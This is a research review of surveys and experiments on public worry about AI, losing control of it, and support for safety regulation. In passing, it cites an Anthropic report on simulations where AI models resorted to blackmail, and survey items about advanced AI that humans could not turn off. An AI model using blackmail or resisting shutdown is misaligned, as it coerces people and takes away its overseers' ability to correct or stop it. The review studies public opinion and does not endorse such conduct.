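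These effects are tiny. A person one standard deviation higher on internal locus of control would score about 0.1 points (0.03 standard deviations) higher on fear through prospective anxiety. The link between external locus of control and fear may be somewhat stronger than it appears, because the survey measured external locus of control with just two questions (reliability 0.45). If both scales were perfectly reliable, the correlation would be about 0.19 instead of 0.11 (0.11/√(0.45 × 0.77)). One of the two questions was about fate getting in the way of people's plans. Kerbage and colleagues note that belief in fate can bring Muslims a sense of calm, so people who agree with this item may not always feel helpless.

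Even a large indirect effect would not show causation, because the survey measured everything at the same time. Suppose that an external locus of control makes people intolerant of uncertainty (a correlation of 0.3), which makes them afraid of AI (a correlation of 0.2). If there is no other connection, locus of control and fear will have a correlation of 0.06 (0.3 × 0.2). But all three correlations would be the same if fear of AI made people intolerant of uncertainty, which then made their locus of control more external, or if intolerance of uncertainty caused both of the others. A larger sample would measure the correlations more precisely but would not show which explanation is right.

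Measuring locus of control first, intolerance of uncertainty some months later and fear of AI later still would help establish the order in which they develop. The sample would also need to be broader, because participants passed the survey link on to people they knew and 74% of respondents were women.

### Fear of AI or anxiety in general?

Some traits predict anxiety about AI partly because they already include it. Uğur and Dursun define technoparanoia as anxiety about surveillance, control or the misuse of AI, and one statement used to measure it is "AI is being secretly used to monitor society". Technoparanoia was one of the two strongest predictors of general AI anxiety in their regression (β = 0.35), but because the two overlap by definition, the result is weak evidence about the role of personality.

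The other strong predictor was "sociotechnical blindness" (β = 0.36), here meaning the feeling that people overlook AI's risks to society. Uğur and Dursun adapted their questions about this feeling from Wang and Wang's AI anxiety scale, which was also their source for the questions on general AI anxiety, so to some extent they were using parts of the scale to predict the scale itself.

Technoparanoia correlated with general AI anxiety at 0.46, close to the average correlation of 0.48 between pairs of AI concerns in Clearer Thinking's survey. This also makes technoparanoia look more like another worry about AI than a separate trait that causes such worries.

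Uğur and Dursun report that adding five psychological predictors raised the variance explained from 8% to 51%, but their test statistic for the full regression (*F* = 45.97) would correspond to about 29%. Whichever figure is right, overlap between the scales could account for much of the increase.

The way people answer surveys may also inflate the links. In the same survey, people who were more anxious about AI were much more willing to learn about it (r = 0.61), and people with more technoparanoia felt more competent with technology (r = 0.46). Both results would make sense if some participants tended to agree with whatever they read. Stein and colleagues found that the wording of negative statements accounted for 21% of the variation shared by their twelve statements. Because they balanced positive and negative statements, their finding on conspiracy mentality is more convincing than the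 one on technoparanoia.

General anxiety is harder to rule out. A person who finds every uncertain situation stressful may report fear of robots, illness and flying. General fearfulness could account for the whole correlation of 0.24 that Kerbage and colleagues found between prospective anxiety and fear of autonomous AI, if it had a correlation of 0.6 with the first and 0.4 with the second (0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24). To test this, researchers could ask the same people about dangers unrelated to AI and control for their answers.

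## Can an experience change how worried a person is?

Reading about the dangers of AI can make people slightly more worried within minutes, according to survey experiments. The main experiments each ended within a single session, so they do not show how long the worry lasts. Only some included questions about losing control of AI. Others measured beliefs about what AI can do, suspicion of the people behind it, or worry about society.

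Most of the participants came from Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for pay, and other people might react more or less strongly.

### Warnings about extinction and loss of control

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. One group read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as a threat to humanity's existence. A second group read about AI's present harms, a third read about its benefits, and a control group read nothing. To keep the tone the same across groups, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*.

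The headlines about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's capability to cause such disasters. On a scale from 1 to 5, ratings rose by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third. On a scale from 1 to 10, also used in the third experiment, they rose by 0.31 points. This increase was about half as large relative to the length of the scale, and it was not significant after correction for the number of tests.

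A higher rating does not necessarily mean more worry. Participants rated how likely AI was to cause "or be capable of causing" each disaster, so someone who learned that a disaster was possible could give a higher rating without expecting it to happen. The headlines also covered extinction in general, not just loss of control.

Hoes and Gilardi found no consistent evidence for some critics' claim that warnings about extinction distract people from harms that AI already causes. In the second experiment, the warnings lowered the perceived impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a 10-point scale, narrowly missing significance after correction. In the larger third experiment, perceived impact rose by 0.11 points, which could easily be chance. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that such results are evidence against distraction in individual readers, but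 that warnings could still draw funding or regulators' attention away from present harms.

Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) used a longer text to test loss of control more directly. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, they gave 97 Americans seven or eight pages of warnings, including a newspaper article about the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton's fears and an Anthropic report on simulations in which AI models resorted to blackmail. Another 718 people read neutral explanations of either language models (the technology behind chatbots) or the recommendation systems that suggest films and products.

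After reading the warnings, people rated AI's effect on society 0.40 points lower on a five-point scale. Ratings rose by about 0.10 points among people who read the neutral texts, so the warnings made a difference of about half a point.

The result for loss of control is harder to interpret because Hou and colleagues used different statements before and after the reading. The first set was easier to accept, and included the statement that AI can influence people's opinions. The second included the statement that humans may no longer be able to turn off sufficiently advanced AI. Agreement with statements about losing control therefore fell in every group. It fell by 0.14 points among people who read the warnings, 0.35 among people who read about language models, and 0.72 among people who read about recommendation systems. Hou and colleagues class the 0.14-point change as inconclusive.

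Comparing the groups avoids this problem, because everyone answered the same two sets of statements. The warnings raised concern about losing control by 0.21 points relative to the neutral text on language models, and by 0.58 points relative to the neutral text on recommendation systems. The margin of error for each difference is about 0.18 points, if answers varied about as much in every group, so the warnings probably did increase concern. The first difference may be smaller because the text on language models included an article about how nobody fully understands them, which could itself be worrying.

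### An evening at Harvard

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* covers an experience that was longer and more personal than reading, but its evidence is weaker. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard University arguing that sufficiently advanced AI threatens humanity with extinction. He then discussed the argument with a moderator, who raised objections, and took audience questions.

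Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause extinction or similarly severe disempowerment, assuming AI companies could proceed largely unimpeded. Among the 89 who answered both before and after the event, the average estimate rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Most (54) did not change their answer, while 29 raised their estimate and six lowered it. The averages are approximate because people chose ranges, such as 40–60%, rather than exact numbers.

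The study had no control group, so the whole rise cannot be credited to the arguments. After an hour on the subject, some people may have given the answer that seemed expected of them, although the survey was anonymous. Of the roughly 180 people who attended, those who found the talk unconvincing may have been less likely to complete the second survey. Soares and the moderator, Greg Kestin, also wrote the study. The audience was already very worried, so the result may not apply to people who would never attend such an event.

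### AI that works by itself

*Suspicious of AI?* (Zhao, van Prooijen and colleagues, 2025) tested whether people become more suspicious of an AI system when they learn that it works by itself, even without a warning that it is dangerous. In an initial survey of 300 Americans, those who saw AI as more autonomous believed more strongly in conspiracy theories about it (r = 0.32). Distrust of AI might have led people to see it as more autonomous, so the researchers followed up with three experiments.

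Participants read about a fictional AI system in a shopping or banking app. Half of them, chosen at random, read that the system could work without users' instructions or information, and the other half read that it needed them. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 how much they agreed with several conspiracy theories. They also rated how much this kind of technology made them worry about society, for example that "something bad is going to happen".

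| Experiment | Increase in perceived autonomy | Increase in conspiracy beliefs | Increase in worry about society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping app, 400 people in the United States | 1.44 | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| Banking app, 400 people in the United States | 0.52 | 0.54 | 0.21 |
| Shopping app, 797 people in the United States and China | 1.93 | 0.70 | 0.48 |

Conspiracy beliefs rose significantly in all three experiments, by about a third to three fifths of a standard deviation. Worry about society rose clearly in the two shopping experiments. In the banking experiment, it rose by 0.21 points with a margin of error of about 0.35, so the increase could be due to chance. The description of the banking app also did much less to make the AI seem autonomous than the descriptions in the shopping experiments did.

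Some of the conspiracy theories were about misuse, with governments or corporations using AI to control society, and others were about loss of control, with AI itself trying to control humanity. Zhao and colleagues combined the two kinds because answers to them were closely related in the initial survey (r = 0.78). The experiments therefore do not show whether autonomy makes people more afraid of AI itself or of the governments and corporations that use it.

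Two details suggest that fear of the AI's owners played a large part. First, a shopping app that needs no instructions has to learn what people want in some other way, and Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their description raised the possibility of privacy invasions. Second, when they varied whom the AI served, conspiracy beliefs were 0.50 to 0.75 points higher if it served the company behind it rather than its users. This effect was about as large as that of autonomy.

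### Human-like language

Critics say that phrases such as "the model thinks" mislead people about what AI is. If so, human-like language might also make it easier to imagine AI escaping control. Hou and colleagues tested this with the 718 people who read neutral texts. Each text had two versions with the same content, but only one used human-like language. For example, one version stated that nobody fully understands how language models "think", and the other referred instead to the mechanisms behind them.

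The wording made almost no difference to concern about losing control. Averaged over the two technologies, concern was 0.03 points higher on a five-point scale with the human-like wording. Hou and colleagues calculated a Bayes factor, which showed that the results were about seven times more likely if wording had no effect than if it had an effect of roughly the size they considered meaningful.

For language models alone, the difference was 0.12 points and the evidence was inconclusive, so a small effect is still possible for the technology most people now think of as AI. People also encounter such language every day for years, and one reading session cannot show the effect of that exposure.

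These results are compatible with the experiments on autonomy, because Zhao and colleagues changed what the AI could do, while Hou and colleagues changed only how the text described it. People seem to react more to the facts they learn about AI than to how those facts are presented. Longer descriptions of the same harms also made no clear difference in the Clearer Thinking survey.

### From misuse to loss of control

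Learning about misuse of AI can also make people feel they are losing control. For *Artificial Intelligence in Election Campaigns* (2024), Jungherr, Rauchfleisch and Wuttke randomly divided 1,985 Americans into four groups in June 2024. One group read that political candidates were using AI to make fictional videos of their opponents behaving badly. Two others read about less deceptive uses, such as drafting emails or tailoring messages to voters, and a control group read nothing.

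Afterwards, people rated their agreement with two statements from 1 to 7: that it becomes harder to make well-informed decisions as AI takes over communication, and that "As AI increasingly takes over decision-making, we risk losing control over our lives." People who had read about the fake videos agreed statistically significantly more. With about 500 people in each group, only differences of about 0.2 points or more would be significant, so the effect was probably at least that large.

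A quarter of the people in the fake-video group could not identify what they had read about. If the text had no effect on them, its effect on the rest of the group was about a third larger than the group's average effect.

This result is some of the best evidence that concern can spread from misuse to loss of control, since the text described only people misusing AI. But someone could agree with a statement about losing control over "our lives" because she no longer knows which videos to believe, without fearing that an AI system will resist shutdown.

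Two of the same researchers later studied a milder experience, being contacted by a campaign's chatbot. For *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach*, Jungherr and Rauchfleisch (2026) surveyed 1,800 people each in the United States and Britain in February and March 2026. Participants named a political issue that mattered to them, then imagined hearing from a campaign on the opposing side. The researchers randomly varied whether a person or a chatbot made contact and whether the aim was to inform or to persuade.

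On a 7-point scale, the chatbot raised the perceived threat to people's freedom by 0.19 points in the United States and 0.27 in Britain. A campaign's attempt to persuade raised it by 0.87 points in the United States and 0.79 in Britain, three to five times the effect of using AI.

The survey's four-item scale of AI risks also included the statement about losing control over our lives. People rated it before they read about the campaign, so the experiment does not show whether contact from a chatbot changes that fear. In the United States, people who rated AI risks higher reacted more strongly to the chatbot. Each extra point on the risk scale added 0.14 points to the chatbot's effect on perceived threat, so the effect was about 0.37 points for people one standard deviation more wary of AI than average and almost zero for people one standard deviation less wary. In Britain, the increase was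 0.08 points and was not significant.

Among Americans, an encounter with AI may mostly affect people who were already wary of it. If this also happens outside surveys, the same news or technology could widen the gap between worried and unworried people even if it reassures nobody.

### Science fiction

Experts often blame films about rebellious machines for people's worry about AI. In *Expert views about missing AI narratives*, most of the experts thought that the dominant stories about AI came from the imagination of science fiction authors rather than from the state of the technology, and that popular culture made views of AI more polarised. These are expert opinions, not measurements of how films affect audiences.

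Comparing science fiction fans with other people would not show whether the films change how worried people are about AI, because people who already find AI threatening may enjoy films about it more. Films could also reduce worry by making an AI takeover look like fantasy.

An experiment could randomly assign half its participants to watch a film about AI escaping control and the other half to watch an equally tense film without AI. The films should be equally tense because any frightening film may raise all sorts of worries for an hour or two. The researchers would need about 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.2 standard deviations. If the effect had halved a month later, they would need about 1,600 people in each group to have the same chance of detecting it.

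### Do politics, religion or knowledge change the effect?

The experiments show little about whose worry is easiest to change, partly because such differences are hard to detect. When researchers split a sample in half, the margin of error on the difference between the two halves' effects is about twice the margin on the overall effect. In Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's American sample, the chatbot's effect was 0.19 points, with a margin of 0.15. The difference between its effects on left-wing and right-wing participants would have a margin of about 0.30, which is larger than the overall effect.

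The clearest result on politics is about support for halting AI development, which is not the same as worry. In another experiment, with 4,451 people, Jungherr and colleagues told some participants that either Democratic or Republican candidates were making fake videos with AI. Democrats became more supportive of a halt whichever party was blamed, so they were not simply reacting against their opponents. Republicans were more supportive to begin with (39%, compared with 28% of Democrats in the control groups). Without a direct test of whether the effect differed between the parties, we can't conclude that Republicans are harder to alarm.

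Zhao and colleagues expected an AI's autonomy to raise suspicion more in the United States than in China, but found no significant difference between the countries. Whether the AI served its users or the company mattered more in China.

None of these teams appears to have tested whether religious people react differently. Jackson and colleagues found that religious people reacted more strongly to reading about advances in AI, but the outcome they measured was religious conviction, not worry. Researchers could easily add questions about religiosity and spirituality to a future experiment, but participants would need to answer them before reading about AI.

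There is more evidence on prior knowledge, though most of it comes from the Harvard event. Average estimates of the risk rose by 12 percentage points among the 15 people who had already heard "a little" about the arguments, by 10 points among those who had heard a moderate amount, and by 3 among those who had heard a great deal. Among ten self-described experts, the average fell by 4 points, but only two changed their answer.

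Newcomers may well learn more from a talk than people who already know the material. But attendees reported their previous knowledge only after the event. Those who had just changed their minds may have felt that they had known little beforehand, which would produce the same pattern. Hou and colleagues' experiment can't show which explanation is right, because they excluded people who had studied computer science or taken a course on AI.

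### Experiences that researchers cannot assign

Researchers cannot ethically defraud participants chosen at random, nor can they randomly assign people to experience sexual deepfake abuse, discrimination, parenthood or the loss of a job to AI. They can ask people to read about a fraud, or stage a harmless imitation of one with their consent. But a participant who knows that her savings are safe does not go through what a real victim does, including finding out whether her bank will help.

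A panel, which surveys the same people repeatedly, is the most practical substitute. Researchers measure everyone's worry, wait for some of them to become victims, and measure it again. They then compare the change among victims with the change among everyone else:

effect = (victims after − victims before) − (others after − others before)

Suppose future fraud victims average 2.8 on a worry scale and other people average 2.6. A year later, after much alarming news, the averages are 3.1 and 2.8. A researcher who surveyed people only then would find a gap of 0.3 points and might attribute all of it to fraud. The panel would show that 0.2 points of the gap existed before the fraud, which leaves an effect of 0.1 points.

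The panel size needed depends mostly on how common the experience is. Cook and colleagues found a gap of about 0.17 standard deviations for cybercrime. If people's worry scores a year apart had a correlation of 0.65 and a fifth of the panel became victims within the year, about 1,200 people would give an 80% chance of detecting an effect of that size. If only 1% became victims, as might happen with deepfake fraud, the panel would need about 19,000 people. Studying rare crimes would therefore mean adding questions about AI to a very large existing panel, or recruiting people at unusually high risk.

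A panel study removes the influence of stable traits, such as a lifelong tendency to worry, but not of other changes in people's lives. A divorce, for example, may make someone both more anxious and easier to defraud. Surveying people several times before the fraud would help by showing whether victims' worry was already rising. Victims dropping out of the study is also a problem, particularly if the most frightened leave first.

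Some events come closer to random assignment. If hackers steal customer data from one of two similar banks, the customers didn't choose whether to be affected, so researchers can compare how worry changes in the two groups. The researchers would have to ask about misuse and loss of control separately.

A big news story that breaks in the middle of a survey can serve the same purpose. People who answer the day before a warning from an AI company should be similar to those who answer the day after, as long as the news does not affect who responds. Such comparisons show how people react to a sudden shock, while a panel can also follow gradual change.

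Worry may have grown gradually. American participants' average agreement that we risk losing control over our lives was 4.41 out of 7 in Jungherr and colleagues' June 2024 experiment and 4.83 in Jungherr and Rauchfleisch's March 2026 survey. This 0.42-point rise is too large to be chance, and about twice the smallest effect that the text on fake videos could have had. But the two samples contained different people, and those in 2024 answered after reading the experiment's texts. Asking the same people both times would have shown whose worry grew and what had happened to them in between.

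## Does worry lead people to support AI safety policy?

Americans who see more danger in AI are much more likely to support slowing its development or banning some kinds of it. This link is far stronger than any between worry and a personal trait, but researchers have not established how much of it is causal. Many people who are not worried about human survival also support broad safety measures. But few voters count AI among the issues that matter most to them.

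### Perceived risk and support for regulation

Bullock, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Public Opinion and The Rise of Digital Minds*, analysed a survey of 1,099 US adults from May to July 2023. They compared support for soft regulation, which slows or limits AI development, with support for strong regulation, which bans some kinds of AI. Respondents rated their agreement with statements about each from 1 to 7. The soft regulation statements were about public campaigns and government rules to slow AI down. The strong regulation statements were about bans on AI smarter than humans, on data centres large enough to train it, and on sentient AI.

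Perceived risk was measured as respondents' average agreement with four statements: that AI is likely to cause human extinction, and that it may harm them personally, people in the United States, and future generations. The measure therefore reflects general concern about harm more than fear of losing control. Respondents agreed more that AI may harm future generations (an average of 5.07) than that it is likely to cause extinction (3.86, just below the midpoint).

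The table gives adjusted associations in standard deviations. Bullock and colleagues controlled for the traits in the table, as well as income, education, race and ethnicity, and how often people encountered AI or news about it.

| Predictor | Support for slowing AI | Support for bans |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived risk | 0.49 | 0.59 |
| Trust in government | 0.16 | 0.12 |
| Trust in AI companies | −0.14 | 0.05 (not significant) |
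| Trust in AI technology | −0.18 | −0.16 |
| Age | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Being a woman | 0.06 | 0.11 |
| More conservative politics | −0.03 (not significant) | 0.04 (not significant) |

On the 7-point scales, someone whose perceived risk is one standard deviation above average would score about 0.8 points higher on support for slowing AI and about 1 point higher on support for bans than an otherwise similar person with average perceived risk.

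Demographic traits, politics and exposure to AI explained only 8% of the variation in support for slowing AI and 6% for bans. Adding the three kinds of trust raised these figures to 28% and 20%, and adding perceived risk raised both to 46%. So people's beliefs about AI's dangers predict whether they want to restrict it much better than their age, gender and politics do.

Part of the link may come from some people's tendency to agree with any statement. Such people would score high on both perceived risk and support for bans, because agreement always raised those scores. The slowdown measure is less vulnerable to this, since one of its three statements was against regulation. This may be one reason perceived risk predicted support for bans better than support for slowing AI.

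The same statement gives a rough estimate of the habit's strength. If people answered consistently, their ratings of "I support" and "I oppose" government regulation that slows AI would add up to 8. The averages were 4.90 and 3.40, which add up to 8.30, so the habit raised each rating by about 0.15 points on average. That is too little to explain why average support was well above the midpoint of 4. But the habit may be much stronger in some people than in others, and those differences could still inflate the link between perceived risk and support.

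### Trust in government, companies and the technology

Trust in government predicted more support for regulation only after Bullock and colleagues controlled for trust in AI companies and AI technology. Without those controls, trust in government had almost no correlation with support for slowing AI (r = −0.05) or for bans (r = −0.01).

The reason is that people who trust government tend to trust the other two as well. Before the researchers added perceived risk, the coefficients for slowing AI were 0.23 for trust in government, −0.27 for trust in companies and −0.37 for trust in the technology. Someone one standard deviation above average in trust in government was typically 0.50 above average in trust in companies and 0.39 in trust in the technology. Combining these figures gives the overall correlation:

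0.23 − (0.27 × 0.50) − (0.37 × 0.39) ≈ −0.05

A campaigner looking for supporters of a slowdown would therefore gain nothing by seeking out people who trust the government.

Two of the three questions used to measure trust in government also asked whether governments have the power to regulate AI, which a person can believe without trusting them to use that power well. When Bullock and colleagues kept only the question about trust, its coefficient fell to 0.08 for both slowdowns and bans. People who reported more trust on that question tended to be less supportive of slowing AI (r = −0.28).

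The survey's closest question to loss of control, whether an AI's creators can control all its current and future versions, is part of the measure of trust in companies. Bullock and colleagues report an average answer of 4.84 out of 7, but this seems to be a copying error. The average for the whole measure implies about 3.4, which would mean that more people answered "no" than "yes". Because this measure counts doubts about control as distrust of companies, the coefficient for perceived risk may leave out some of the influence of fear of losing control.

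### Worried people who distrust the government

Stephanie Stewart, a science teacher in Utah, told the Associated Press in autumn 2026 that she was deeply concerned about AI's effects on children and frustrated by President Trump's opposition to regulating it. She also thought politicians of both parties were "just sitting there". Someone with her views might want new rules, or might give up on them because she expects the government to fail.

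Bullock and colleagues' coefficients suggest that worry usually outweighs this distrust. If a person were one standard deviation above average in perceived risk, one below average in trust in government, and average otherwise, her support would be 0.33 standard deviations above average for slowing AI (0.49 − 0.16) and 0.47 above average for bans (0.59 − 0.12). On the 7-point scales, that is about 5.3 and 5.5.

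A worried person who distrusts the government probably distrusts AI companies and their technology too. If her trust in both is also one standard deviation below average, her predicted support for slowing AI rises to 0.65 standard deviations above average, compared with 0.49 for an equally worried person with average trust in everything. Support for bans would be about the same for both people. General distrust therefore doesn't seem to weaken support for restricting AI, because distrust of the companies offsets distrust of the government.

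These predictions assume that worry has the same effect on everyone. Bullock and colleagues did not test whether it has less effect on people who think regulators are useless, a group that could include many who are frightened but resigned.

Many Americans are uneasy about both AI and its regulators. In FIRE's *Americans overwhelmingly want free speech protected in AI regulation* (2026), a poll by a free-speech group, 72% were at least somewhat concerned about everyday use of AI and 72% about government regulation of it, so at least 44% must have had both concerns. In CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately*, majorities in every age group and at every level of education had this doubt.

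The people most confident in the regulator may be among the least eager for regulation. Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence* reports that 36% of voters were confident in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly, compared with 57% of supporters of Trump's MAGA movement. In the same poll, Republicans were less likely than Democrats to think that AI use was moving too quickly. This pattern would help explain why trust in government correlates positively with support for regulation only after researchers adjust for other beliefs.

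### Cultural values

Some people may oppose regulation because of their general outlook rather than their view of AI. *What governs attitudes toward artificial intelligence adoption and governance?* (O'Shaughnessy, Schiff and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 3,524 US adults in April and May 2021 and measured four cultural values with four questions each. Individualists think people should secure their own well-being without help or interference from society. Egalitarians want more equality between groups. Risk-averse people avoid small risks even when that means giving up larger benefits. Techno-sceptics are uncomfortable with new technology and cynical about its developers' intentions.

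All four values were important predictors of attitudes to AI uses ranging from medical diagnosis to weapons. People who expected more benefit from AI were more supportive of using it, but no more or less supportive of governing it. The researchers also surveyed 425 students finishing a graduate course in AI, who were more supportive than the public of using AI but not more supportive of regulating it.

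O'Shaughnessy and colleagues used a structural equation model, which fits several regressions at once based on a diagram of which variables influence which. In their diagram, values influence attitudes but not the reverse. This assumption is reasonable, since few people would become individualists because of AI, but the data cannot confirm it. The survey also predates ChatGPT and had no questions about losing control of AI.

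Individualism could explain why two equally frightened people disagree about policy. Bullock and colleagues controlled for political orientation, which overlaps with individualism, but not for individualism itself. More than half of the variation in support for slowdowns and bans remained unexplained in their study, and values such as individualism may account for some of it.

### Does worry cause the support?

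Bullock and colleagues measured worry and policy views in the same survey, so they could not show that one causes the other. Dislike of AI companies may lead a person to say both that AI is dangerous and that governments should restrain it. Someone who already supports a ban may emphasise the dangers to justify it.

Experiments provide some limited evidence on this question. Bullock and colleagues cite Heinrich and Witko (2024), who found that describing AI as a replacement for workers increased support for regulation among people who knew more about technology. In the experiment by Jungherr and colleagues on fake campaign videos, Democrats became more supportive of halting AI development. But researchers can't randomly assign how much people worry. They can only assign what people read, and a text about fake videos may make a halt seem sensible without making anyone more afraid. Neither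 experiment used a warning about loss of control.

Bullock and colleagues found that more conservative Americans were slightly more supportive of bans in 2023 (by 0.11 standard deviations, adjusted for demographic traits and exposure to AI). The difference shrank to a non-significant 0.04 when the researchers also held trust and perceived risk constant. In 2024, Jungherr and colleagues still found more support for a halt among Republicans than Democrats.

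Liberals have since become more worried than conservatives about AI ending humanity, and Democrats now seem more willing than Republicans to restrict AI. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* reports that 65% of Americans think the government has done too little to regulate AI. That share is 77% among Democrats, 72% among independents and 53% among Republicans.

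If worry about AI increases support for safety policy, a party that overtakes the other in worry should also overtake it in support, and this appears to have happened. But party leaders could have shifted both at once. The survey questions also changed, which matters because someone can want more regulation without wanting a ban, and Democrats tend to favour regulation of many industries. The reversal is consistent with worry causing policy support but does not prove it.

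### Support among people who are not worried

Many people who do not fear for human survival still support AI safety measures. A September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll found that 91% of Americans thought it important for the United States to establish guardrails for AI systems, including 74% who thought it very important. A quarter of respondents said they were not concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Even if that quarter included everyone who did not call guardrails important, almost two thirds of it (16% of the sample) would still have called them important.

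People who are extremely worried do not always support extreme policies either. When respondents chose among four options for what American AI companies should do, 30% wanted them to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47% wanted them to slow down. Since 38% had been very concerned about human survival, at least a fifth of that group did not choose to stop. CBS News also found in September that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it.

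The clearest evidence on loss of control comes from an Associated Press and NORC poll of 2,140 adults, taken from 24 to 28 September. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that this share was similar among Democrats and Republicans, although more Democrats (76%) than Republicans (54%) thought AI was developing too fast.

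Almost everyone who thinks about it will prefer that humans control AI. People disagree more about how quickly companies should move and how much the government should do. In June 2025, Pew Research Center found that Democrats and Republicans were equally concerned about AI in daily life but still differed in their views on regulation.

In Bullock and colleagues' study, women supported AI slowdowns and bans more than men did, and lower trust in AI or its makers may explain more of this difference than perceived danger does. Adjusted for other demographic traits, politics and exposure to AI, the gaps were about 0.28 standard deviations for slowing AI and 0.34 for bans. (These are twice the standardised coefficients, because a variable that splits people into two equal groups has a standard deviation of 0.5.) Holding trust constant as well reduced the gaps to about 0.14 and 0.22, and then adding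 perceived risk barely changed them. But trust and perceived risk overlap, so risk might have explained more if the researchers had added it first.

The findings on age are inconsistent. Older people were slightly more supportive of slowdowns and bans in 2023. In the Fox News poll on blue-collar jobs, voters aged 65 and over were more likely than those under 30 to think AI use was moving too quickly, but in the AP-NORC poll, people under 30 were more worried about the pace than people aged 60 or older.

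Young people's falling trust in businesses could be one reason for the change. Gallup (2026) found that the share of adults under 30 with at least some trust in businesses to use AI responsibly fell from 30% in 2025 to 20% in 2026. Bullock and colleagues' results suggest that people who trust AI companies less are more likely to want a slowdown, though Gallup asked about businesses in general.

People who worry about AI taking jobs are also more likely to support restrictions. In a March 2026 survey of 2,500 adults, CBS News (2026) found that more people wanted government policy to restrict AI than to promote it. People who expected AI to reduce the number of jobs were especially likely to favour restriction. A large majority for regulation is therefore not evidence that most people fear AI takeover. Religious Americans' greater support for banning sentient AI may also come more from moral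 objections than from fear.

### How deep does the support go?

Few people will tell a pollster that they oppose AI "guardrails", because the word suggests safety and could mean anything from a warning label to a ban. Agreeing also requires no sacrifice, so a better test of support is to ask people what they would give up for AI safety policy.

Quinnipiac mentioned a possible drawback in its question, and found that 86% supported requiring AI companies to meet independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development", while 9% were opposed. But 77% in the same poll wanted companies to slow down or stop, so most respondents saw slower development as a benefit.

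Falling behind China is a more serious drawback, at least to some voters. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports a Fox News poll in which eight in ten voters preferred a careful approach that managed risks, while two in ten preferred a rapid advance to stay ahead of countries like China. But the careful option was easy to choose because it didn't mention that China might take the lead as a result. In the AP-NORC poll, fewer than half of adults considered competing with China highly important, and about half said the same about promoting innovation. These figures are far below the eight in ten who wanted human control, so people were not simply calling every goal important.

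A survey experiment by Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, forced people to choose between goals for AI regulation. In December 2025, 14,239 people in Brazil, China, Germany, India, South Africa, the United Kingdom and the United States compared pairs of invented proposals for regulating AI in workplaces, policing and warfare. The researchers randomly varied whether each proposal put safety or innovation first, gave authority to governments or companies, and operated nationally or internationally.

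People chose proposals for safety 12 percentage points more often than proposals for innovation. The other two features mattered about a quarter as much. If the researchers drew each feature independently, half of all pairs had the same goal on both sides, which hides part of the preference. In pairs with different goals, the safety proposal would have won about 62% of the time:

0.5 × 50% + 0.5 × 62% = 56%, compared with 44% for innovation

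That is a clear majority, but much smaller than polls on guardrails suggest. The preference was strongest in the United Kingdom, Germany and the United States, and was not statistically significant in China. It was also stronger among people who saw AI as risky, unpredictable or likely to affect them personally, but left–right ideology made no difference.

Across the seven countries, trust in government did not predict agreement that AI requires regulation. Bullock and colleagues found that, in the United States, trust was linked to support for slowdowns and bans after adjustment for other factors. Both findings could hold, because a person can think that AI needs rules without trusting the government enough to support a ban. The experiment is also a limited test of fear of losing control, since workplaces and policing mostly raise other worries.

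The table compares these results with the share of voters who put AI among their most important issues. The questions differ in subject as well as difficulty, so the costs they mention cannot explain the whole decline.

| What people said | Survey | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Guardrails for AI are important | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 91% |
| Require independent safety standards, even if they slow AI | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 86% |
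| Develop AI carefully rather than race to stay ahead of China | Fox News, December 2025 | About 80% |
| Companies should slow or stop AI development | Quinnipiac, September 2026 | 77% |
| AI is developing too fast | AP-NORC, September 2026 | 64% |
| Chose a safety proposal over an innovation proposal | Lundgren and Tallberg, seven countries, December 2025 | About 62% (calculated) |
| AI is one of my top two issues | Registered voters, May–June 2026 | 6% |

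None of these questions asked people to accept a personal cost, such as higher taxes or more expensive products. AIPI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation, says in its *AI Safety Majority Report* (2026) that pollsters have rarely measured what the public prefers when weighing the trade-offs of each approach.

### Salience and the 2026 midterms

Voters can call a problem urgent and still care more about other things. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, 77% of voters said it was extremely or very urgent for the federal government to address AI regulation (Balara, 2026, *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation*). Within days, another poll found that only 6% of voters named AI as one of their top two issues.

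Survey questions that ask about the importance of only one issue exaggerate how much it matters to people. *Artificial Intelligence Voters Want Regulation and Job Protection* (Harbath) reports that 81% of voters called it essential or important for 2028 presidential candidates to have a clear plan for AI regulation and job protection. Because the question combines the two, someone who cares only about jobs would agree. Voters can also call a plan important on dozens of other issues.

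Before the November 2026 midterm elections, few voters had a strong reason to choose a party based on AI. When Fox News asked in April which party would handle AI better, almost every voter picked one. But when AP-NORC let people reject both parties in September, 39% did. Another 23% trusted the Democrats more, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and nearly two in ten trusted both equally. Many of the preferences in the April poll were evidently weak.

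The Associated Press reported in October that data centres had become prominent in major election races. These campaigns are poor evidence that fear of losing control to AI was influencing votes, because a voter who objects to a data centre may be thinking about electricity bills or noise.

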